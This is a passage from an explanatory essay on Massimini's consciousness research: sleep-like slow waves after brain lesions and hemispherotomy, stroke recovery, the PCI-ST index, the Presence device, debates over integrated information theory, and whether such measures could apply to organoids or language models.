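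Strokes happen without warning, so researchers almost never have a recording from before the damage. Russo, Pigorini and colleagues avoided this problem in *Focal lesions induce large-scale percolation of sleep-like intracerebral activity in awake humans* (2021) by studying 21 epilepsy patients whose doctors were going to destroy small areas of seizure-producing tissue by heating them through the implanted electrodes. Each lesion was an ellipsoid with radii of about 3 and 1.5 millimetres. The team recorded about 12 minutes of wakefulness before the procedure and another 12 after it. For 19 of the patients, they also had a recording of natural sleep for comparison.

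After the procedure, slow waves like those of the patient's own sleep appeared in the waking brain. They were most common within about 29 millimetres of a lesion and became weaker with distance, but some appeared as far as 60 millimetres away. These distant waves followed particular long-range connections, which the team had mapped beforehand by stimulating one pair of electrodes at a time. Because each patient served as their own control, this is the clearest evidence that damage can cause the waves. The recordings were too short to show how long the waves last, and all the lesions were in people with epilepsy.

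Neurologists have known since the early twentieth century that an injury can disturb regions far from the damage, an effect they call diaschisis. Spreading slow waves could partly explain it.

### Islands of awareness

In 2020 Massimini, the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientist Anil Seth asked whether cortex that receives no information from the senses and controls no muscles could be conscious on its own. Such an "island of awareness" would have experiences, perhaps something like dreams, but nobody could detect it by watching behaviour or asking questions.

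Some people have such isolated cortex. In hemispherotomy, an operation for severe childhood epilepsy, surgeons disconnect the diseased cortex, which can be an entire hemisphere, from the rest of the brain. They leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply, but it receives no signals from outside except, in some cases, smell. The other hemisphere is enough to keep the child conscious.

Two earlier brain-imaging studies had found that activity in the isolated hemisphere was still organised into the usual networks. In one, the researchers interpreted this as a sign of a possible island of awareness. But the same networks can persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma, so their presence is weak evidence of experience.

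In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Massimini, Bayne and Seth, analysed routine EEG recordings of ten awake children, who were 2 to 11 years old before surgery. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large region at the side and back of the brain in three. The post-surgery recordings were made roughly 7 to 35 months after the operation. To judge how deeply "asleep" the disconnected tissue was, the researchers compared its activity with recordings from 44 healthy children who had napped through every stage of non-REM sleep.

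Their main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the power of the EEG falls as frequency rises. Doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter if the exponent is −2, and to an eighth if it is −3. A more negative exponent means that slow activity is more dominant.

After surgery, the exponent of the isolated cortex became more negative in all ten children and settled between the averages for the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. The connected hemisphere stayed in the waking range. In the children who had a whole hemisphere disconnected, the healthy hemisphere also lost its links with the other side, but its activity did not slow significantly. The isolated cortex therefore probably slowed mainly because it lost input from the thalamus and other deep structures.

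The slow waves are evidence against awareness because, in people who can report their experience, they usually occur when awareness is absent. In one large survey that Colombo and colleagues cite, about 70 per cent of reports from the deepest stage of sleep described no experience. Within non-REM sleep, people are also more likely to report no dream when their brains show more slow activity and less fast activity. The mechanism also suggests a lack of awareness, since slow waves reflect OFF-periods, which interrupt the lasting exchanges between brain regions that many researchers think consciousness requires.

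But in the same survey, about 30 per cent of reports from deep sleep described some kind of experience. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious while their EEG shows prominent slow waves. Activity in the isolated cortex also differed from ordinary sleep. Its waves were smaller and longer, and it lacked spindles, the short bursts of rhythmic activity that depend on the thalamus. Researchers have validated the spectral exponent in people whose behaviour or reports gave some indication of whether they were conscious, but no such check is possible for an isolated cortex. Scalp electrodes can also miss small areas of wake-like activity.

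TMS–EEG would be a more demanding test, and Colombo and colleagues propose it along with recordings from inside the isolated tissue. In the 2024 comparison by Casarotto and her colleagues, minimally conscious patients had high PCI scores even when their resting EEG was severely abnormal. A high score in an isolated hemisphere would make the slow waves much weaker evidence that it is unconscious.

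### Recovery after stroke

By 2024 Massimini was treating these findings as a basis for rehabilitation. In *Sleep-like cortical dynamics during wakefulness and their network effects following brain injury* (2024), Massimini, Corbetta and colleagues argue that the slow waves long familiar to neurologists are intrusions of sleep-like activity that disrupt networks and impair behaviour. They outline how treatment might "reawaken" the affected tissue.

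If they are right, the waves should diminish as patients improve. In *Reduction of sleep-like perilesional slow waves and clinical evolution after stroke* (2025), Sarasso, D'Ambrosio and colleagues followed 12 stroke patients through rehabilitation stays averaging 12 weeks. They stimulated intact cortex within 2 centimetres of the damage at the start and end of the stay, and the matching area in the other hemisphere for comparison.

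The patients' average score on a standard scale of stroke severity fell from 7.2 to 4.3. The slow wave near the damage shrank from 880 to 667 microvolts, and a local variant of PCI, which has a different scale from PCI itself, rose from 11.6 to 14.0. The healthy hemisphere, which scored about 18 on this variant, did not change significantly. Patients whose slow waves shrank more tended to improve more (ρ = 0.62), as did those whose local complexity rose more (ρ = −0.68, negative because a falling severity score means improvement).

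These correlations only just reached statistical significance. The loss of fast activity, the more direct sign of an OFF-period, also diminished, but the amount of change did not correlate with recovery (ρ = −0.18). The study had no group without rehabilitation, and inflammation around a stroke subsides with time, so the slow waves and the disability could both have faded for some other reason. Sarasso and colleagues disclose that Massimini co-founded Intrinsic Powers, a University of Milan spin-off, and that Sarasso advises it.

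Ziemann and colleagues describe another study in which slow activity linking frontal and parietal regions increased after stroke. Early disruption of this network predicted how well patients could move three months later, and the network returned to normal as patients recovered. These findings support an association between slow activity and impaired movement, but they do not yet support the claim that removing the slow waves would help.

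### Models, the thalamus and NEMESIS

Computer models let researchers test a suspected cause by changing it, which they cannot do just by observing patients. *Adaptation Shapes Local Cortical Reactivity* (2023) describes a simulated network in which the researchers could vary adaptation, the tendency of neurons to tire after firing. They chose a 2-millisecond stimulus that never caused an OFF-period at the waking setting and always caused one at the deep-sleep setting, so the model's behaviour at those two settings is expected. A more useful finding is that a stimulus could also reveal OFF-periods that were not apparent in the network's spontaneous activity, which matches what Rosanova found in patients. Models of brain lesions followed in 2026.

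The role of the thalamus is less clear. The hemispherotomy study suggests that cortex can produce slow waves without it, but in an intact brain some of the response to a pulse may come from signals that travel to the thalamus and back. In *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* (2023), Claar, Rembado and colleagues found that this loop shapes the response in mice. Their team included Koch and Simone Russo, first author on the 2021 lesion study. In 2025 Massimini and Koch published work on thalamic feedback in mice and humans. The question matters for treatment because treating a bistable patch of cortex might require stimulating another area, such as the thalamus.

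The NEMESIS project now combines much of this work. Massimini collaborates on it with the neurologist Maurizio Corbetta, the physiologist Mavi Sanchez-Vives and the computational neuroscientist Gustavo Deco, all of whom also co-wrote the 2024 paper. According to CORDIS's *Reawakening an injured brain*, a page in the European Union's research database, the project has a Synergy Grant from the European Research Council and is hosted by an institution in Padua. It is meant to test whether disconnected networks are in a sleep-like state, and to build whole-brain models that predict the effect of an individual patient's lesion. The last step is to run small trials that combine brain stimulation with behavioural training.

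When the stroke study appeared in May 2025, no one had yet shown that stimulation could reawaken such tissue in patients. Sarasso and colleagues cite evidence that drugs, light-controlled switches and electrical or magnetic stimulation can alter slow waves in experimental models, but leave their use after stroke to future research. Several treatments, including the drugs zolpidem and amantadine and electrical stimulation of the thalamus, have improved the behaviour of individual patients with severe brain injuries. Rosanova and colleagues noted in 2018 that there was no reliable way to measure how these treatments affected the cortex.

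Suppressing the waves in the first days after an injury could also be a mistake, because they may save energy, protect neurons from overexcitation and help nerve fibres regrow. In *Unresponsive or just asleep*, a commentary on the 2020 study, Krone and Vyazovskiy ask whether the slow waves around an injury have a function. The 2025 study of 12 patients cannot show whether they do, because each patient was first recorded at least two weeks after the stroke.

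## The hospital device, the books and consciousness beyond patients

The original PCI is hard to use outside a research laboratory because, as Ziemann and colleagues note, it requires at least 60 EEG channels, a model of the sources inside the head and complex statistics. In 2019 Renzo Comolatti, Adenauer Casali, Massimini and others published a faster version called PCI-ST (ST for "state transitions"). A computer can calculate it in under a second, and it works on almost any recording of how a brain responds to a pulse.

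### Counting state transitions

PCI measures how hard a response is to compress, whereas PCI-ST measures how often the response changes. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* describes the two procedures side by side. PCI-ST has three steps:

1. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, rewrites the signals from all the electrodes as a smaller set of underlying waveforms, or components. If every electrode traces the same curve, one component describes them all. The researchers keep the components that together account for 99 per cent of the variation in the response, and drop any that barely stand out from the activity before the pulse.
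2. For each component, the program compares its value at every moment with its value at every other moment. Two moments count as the same state if the values differ by less than a threshold, ε. This gives each moment a row of "same" and "different", and the program counts how often the row switches between the two.
3. The program does the same for the activity before the pulse, subtracts that count, and adds up the results for all the components:

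PCI-ST = Σ max over ε of [N(response) − k · N(baseline)]

N is the average number of switches per row, with the baseline adjusted to the length of the response. The weight k, which was 1.2 in the laboratory's stroke study, helps avoid counting changes the brain would have produced anyway.

Two made-up components, each with eight moments and a flat baseline, show the effect:

| Values of the component | Switches per row | Contribution to PCI-ST |
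|---|---|---|
| 0 0 3 3 3 3 0 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 3 0 3 0 3 0 3 | 7 | 7 |

The first resembles the single slow wave of a sleeping brain and scores low. The second scores high on PCI-ST although it is perfectly regular and would compress well, so PCI and PCI-ST can disagree in principle.

The original index needed a source estimate because neighbouring scalp electrodes pick up overlapping signals. PCI-ST handles this overlap in its first step, which groups the signals that electrodes share into the same component. It therefore needs no model of the head, and researchers can use it with a few electrodes, with electrodes inside the brain, or in another species.

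Comolatti and his co-authors validated the index on recordings from 108 healthy people and 108 brain-injured patients. According to Ziemann and colleagues, its sensitivity was 91.9 per cent, slightly below that of the original, and it still picked out the unresponsive patients with high complexity. Later studies found that it also helped predict recovery and worked best on activity at 9 to 12 cycles per second, though the result for that frequency band needs confirming in another group of patients.

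The first use of the perturbational method in living animals was in Oslo. For *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (2021), Arena, Comolatti and colleagues implanted electrodes in 12 rats and stimulated the motor cortex with millisecond-long electrical pulses. The responses were complex when the rats were awake and far simpler under propofol and sevoflurane. Fast activity faded first and the locking to the pulse weakened afterwards, as Massimini's group had found in sleeping epilepsy patients. Under ketamine, the measures no longer changed together. Reports of dreaming, which rats cannot give, would be most useful for this drug.

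Claar and colleagues found a similar drop in 31 mice, from an average PCI-ST of 45.5 awake to 16.5 under the anaesthetic isoflurane. But PCI-ST has no upper limit, and its value depends on the recording set-up. In the stroke study, which used only the four electrodes nearest the coil, waking patients averaged about 18 in the healthy hemisphere, close to the average for anaesthetised mice. A cut-off from one kind of recording therefore can't be used for another.

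### Presence and Intrinsic Powers

The method needed less unwieldy equipment as well as a faster calculation. According to the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation's *Creating a Simple System for Measuring Consciousness at the Bedside*, a TMS–EEG session used to occupy a team for several hours and involve at least three computers. In a four-year project, Massimini, Rosanova and Casarotto worked with a brain stimulation group at the Medical University of South Carolina to fit everything onto one wheeled cart that looks like an ultrasound machine.

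Massimini also has a commercial stake in bringing the method to hospitals through Intrinsic Powers, a spin-off he co-founded, as Sarasso and colleagues disclosed in the stroke study. *Integrated Information Theory* (Tononi and Boly, 2025) discloses that Tononi sits on the company's board and has a financial interest in it. Massimini could profit from a technology whose accuracy his own laboratory studies. Such an arrangement is common in medical research and is not a sign of wrongdoing, but it makes tests by independent groups more important.

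The company's product is a TMS–EEG device called Presence. *Intrinsic Powers, Inc*, a profile by the start-up programme Creative Destruction Lab, describes it as detecting consciousness in unresponsive patients after head injury, cardiac arrest or stroke, and as providing "reliable prognostic insights" for intensive care. The wording is promotional, and the claims need to be tested in trials with these patients.

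A related patent application names Tononi, Koch, Massimini, Casarotto and Michele Colombo as inventors and covers a method that does not calculate PCI. *Method and Apparatus for Detecting Consciousness*, a page from WARF, the foundation that licenses the University of Wisconsin's inventions, explains that the method looks for "reverberant" activity, in which neurons keep exciting one another after the pulse. It counts the positive peaks in the response, measures their frequencies, and uses their phase to check that the pulse caused them. A cortex that falls into an OFF-period should produce few such peaks. The method works almost in real time and may need fewer electrodes and pulses than PCI. It needs its own validation, because the results for PCI do not carry over to a different calculation.

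The registered trial of an algorithm called Presence-IP1.0 is a first step. According to Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes registry entries, researchers in Madison plan to record 30 healthy adults awake and asleep with a reduced set of electrodes. The neurologist Melanie Boly leads the trial, which started in March 2026 and should end in May 2027. Its main outcome is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the algorithm scores a randomly chosen recording from a conscious state higher than one from an unconscious state. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

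Even a perfect result would not show whether the approach works in hospital patients with brain injuries, because the trial includes none, and ordinary EEG is most misleading in damaged brains. The trial also classifies recordings as conscious or unconscious by behaviour and physiology. Some sleepers report experiences even from deep sleep, so a few of the "unconscious" recordings may be mislabelled.

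Massimini's public claims are more restrained than those in the company profile. In Cerati's interview for the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, *Italian research that measures invisible consciousness*, Massimini says that PCI complements clinical judgement and does not replace it. He says that the Don Gnocchi foundation, the University of Wisconsin and Massachusetts General Hospital already use the index, and that American centres are testing it to gain official clinical recognition.

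### Two books with Tononi

Massimini and Tononi had presented the ideas behind the index to general readers well before there was a company. In *Nulla di più grande* ("Nothing greater", 2013), they start from the observation that consciousness is what vanishes in dreamless sleep and returns when we wake or dream. Oxford University Press published the 212-page English version, *Sizing up Consciousness*, in 2018. Its opening chapter, "A Brain in your Hand", recalls the autopsy scene in Massimini's lectures.

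The book uses IIT to explain the puzzles that Massimini raises in his lectures. According to the theory, the cerebellum seems to add nothing to consciousness because its circuits work largely in isolation, like the separate photodiodes in a camera sensor. Consciousness fades in dreamless sleep because the cortex, though still active, can no longer sustain varied exchanges between its regions. The same principle should apply to cases where behaviour is no guide to consciousness, such as an island of working cortex in a badly damaged brain, an octopus or dolphin, or a machine that drives and answers difficult questions better than people do.

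These puzzles do not all support the theory equally. Neurologists knew about the cerebellum and dreamless sleep before Tononi proposed the theory, so explaining them is a minimum requirement. The predictions about sleep and anaesthesia that Massimini tested in Madison and Milan are stronger evidence. For the octopus and the machine, the theory gives guidance that no one can check independently.

CHOICE, a review magazine for academic libraries, called the book "essential" for all readers and said it would be hard to find a better introduction to the neuroscience of consciousness. The bookseller quotes this review as an endorsement, so it is weak evidence of how specialists received the argument.

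### PCI is not Φ

Besides the books, Massimini's work on IIT includes a 2016 review of the theory in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, written with Tononi, Boly and Koch. PCI does not measure Φ (phi), the quantity IIT defines, but the two are easily confused because PCI grew out of the theory's emphasis on integration and differentiation.

Φ expresses how much a system's power to affect itself depends on the system being whole. To calculate it, a theorist compares the intact system with versions cut into parts, and looks for the cut that makes the least difference. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and the system is really two or more separate things. The calculation grows very quickly with the system's size. A system of n on–off elements has 2ⁿ possible states and can be divided in two in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways. With 10 elements, that is 1,024 states and 511 divisions. With 300 elements, there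 are about 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and a human cortex has billions of neurons.

PCI records the response to pulses at one or a few places, without cuts or a survey of possible states. IIT also requires more of a conscious system than integration and differentiation. Tononi and Boly list five requirements, including definite borders and a particular internal structure, neither of which PCI measures.

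The index can therefore be valid even if IIT is false, because its main support is its agreement with what people in the 2016 benchmark reported. A high or low PCI gives IIT only indirect support. A critical review, *Integrated information theory* (2026), calls the results encouraging and counts them among the evidence consistent with the theory. But several rival theories can also explain them, as with the 2005 sleep experiment.

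This distinction matters because IIT has been attacked unusually harshly. The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano, who developed the competing attention schema theory, calls it pseudoscience and "magicalist". In 2023 more than a hundred researchers also called it pseudoscience in an open letter. They objected that its central claims had not been tested and that it implies consciousness in very unlikely places, such as an inactive grid of logic gates. *Nature Neuroscience* published a version of their case in 2025, and also published a reply by Tononi, Massimini and colleagues. In the reply, they describe the dispute as a clash between two paradigms, in which proponents of IIT start from experience and ask what a physical system must be like to have it, while critics start from what brains do.

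The critics are right that success with PCI cannot establish the theory's stranger implications. Those implications follow from identifying consciousness with a particular causal structure, and no TMS experiment has tested that identification. But "pseudoscience" is a poor description of a research programme that predicted how the cortex's response would change in sleep and could have been wrong. Massimini has also worked with supporters of other theories. In 2024 he and 11 co-authors published "An integrative, multiscale view on neural theories of consciousness", which argues that several of the main theories may be compatible because they explain different aspects of consciousness.

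### Organoids and other populations

Researchers can use PCI in patients without relying on a theory of consciousness because other people with similar brains can report their experience. This support weakens as they apply the method to systems less like a human adult.

In 2018 Massimini and the bioethicist Andrea Lavazza wrote about brain organoids, small three-dimensional pieces of neural tissue grown from human stem cells. Organoids develop connections and electrical activity, and Massimini and Lavazza thought organoids were more likely to become sentient to some degree in the future than to be sentient already. They proposed that researchers could in principle use PCI to look for sentience, and argued that any sign of it would call for an ethical discussion of how laboratories use the tissue.

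*Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* shows that the complexity of such tissue can be measured, by applying complexity measures to networks of cortical neurons grown in a dish. Interpreting the result is much harder. In people, waking and dreamless states fix the two ends of the scale, but no one knows of a conscious state in an organoid that could serve as a reference.

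Massimini returned to this problem in "Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond" (2024), written with 12 co-authors, including Bayne, Seth and the neuroscientist Steve Fleming. They argue that new tests are urgently needed for brain-injured people, infants, animals, organoids and AI, and that most existing tests are of little use for the populations that need them most. They classify tests by which populations they apply to, how reliably they detect consciousness and avoid false alarms, and how much confidence the evidence justifies.

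Researchers can extend a test of consciousness in steps, first finding several measures that agree in adults who can report their experience, then trying them in the most similar population that cannot, and revising the measures if they start to disagree. They have already extended PCI from healthy adults to patients, where the nine high-scoring unresponsive patients of 2016 showed how hard it is to confirm a result. Rats are a plausible further step because their cortex responds to several anaesthetics much as ours does. There is no obvious way to extend the test to computers with this approach, because they have no cortex.

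### ChatGPT and the simulated brain

Massimini nevertheless sees a connection between patients and computers. When Cerati asks him about systems such as ChatGPT in the Il Sole 24 Ore interview, he replies that with a silent patient we risk denying consciousness that is there, while "in the artificial system we risk attributing it where it is not." Both errors come from confusing behaviour with experience. He adds that PCI and similar measures can give the distinction a physical and verifiable basis. The interview is undated but mentions an upcoming talk on 10 November, which was in 2025 according to the programme, Istituto Lombardo's *Sviluppo ed evoluzione* (2025).

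The first half of the argument is persuasive. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including people's descriptions of their feelings, so it could describe experiences fluently without having any. However, work from Massimini's own group gives reason to doubt that PCI could settle the matter.

In *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics* (2025), a study that Massimini co-supervised, Gaglioti, Cardinale and colleagues simulated a human brain as 998 connected nodes. Three equations at each node track the average voltages of the excitatory and inhibitory neurons and the number of open potassium channels. The team gave the model a simulated 2-millisecond pulse, once with the software's default settings and once with settings tuned to resemble a waking brain. Only the tuned version produced the widespread and varied response that gets a high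 PCI score. Its main rhythm at rest was also close to a relaxed person's, at 11.7 cycles per second, compared with 21.6 in the default version.

The two versions used the same equations and map of connections and differed only in their settings. If a high PCI were enough for consciousness, adjusting these settings would have made a computer program conscious. Hardly anyone would accept this, and IIT rules it out because it holds that consciousness depends on the computer's physical structure, not on what the program simulates. Tononi and Boly argue that present-day computers could match everything people do without experiencing anything. The simulation is therefore also a clear case in which a high PCI should not be accompanied by a high Φ.

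Other groups also compute the index in simulations, for example in *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*. The score is therefore evidence of consciousness only in combination with what researchers already know about human brains. The simulations don't count against using PCI in patients, since they are meant to reproduce the responses of a real brain.

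A low score from a language model would be equally hard to interpret. An experimenter could alter some of the model's internal values and record what changed, but would have to decide which values to alter, how long to record and what counts as a response. Researchers can check such choices in people against their reports of experience, but they can't do this with a language model because the reliability of its reports is in doubt. Massimini's statement is easier to defend as a general principle than as a proposal to run PCI on ChatGPT. The principle is that we should examine how a system works and not only what it says.

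Massimini's collaborators now openly disagree about how far to separate consciousness from behaviour. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, which Massimini did not co-write, Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and Tononi argue that AI running on silicon is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should assume by default that it is not. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default*, objects that they define intelligence so broadly that it includes anything a system does. Any ability that a scientist could measure in a machine would then count as mere intelligence, and argument alone would rule out machine consciousness before anyone did an experiment.

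Fleming agrees that fluent language can mislead people about today's chatbots. But he points out that researchers made progress on human consciousness by comparing conscious and unconscious processing, and that this work identified functions such as metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. He thinks experiments should determine whether these functions depend on biological details. He expects tests to expose imitations of consciousness, just as adding a row to the board can expose a chess program that only seems to understand the game.

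Massimini's remarks in the interview do not go as far as the *Nature* article, but Fleming's objection is relevant to them too. Researchers came to trust PCI because it matched what people reported after waking from sleep or anaesthesia, and reports are a kind of behaviour. If nothing a machine says or does could ever count as evidence, researchers could not validate a physical measure for machines either.
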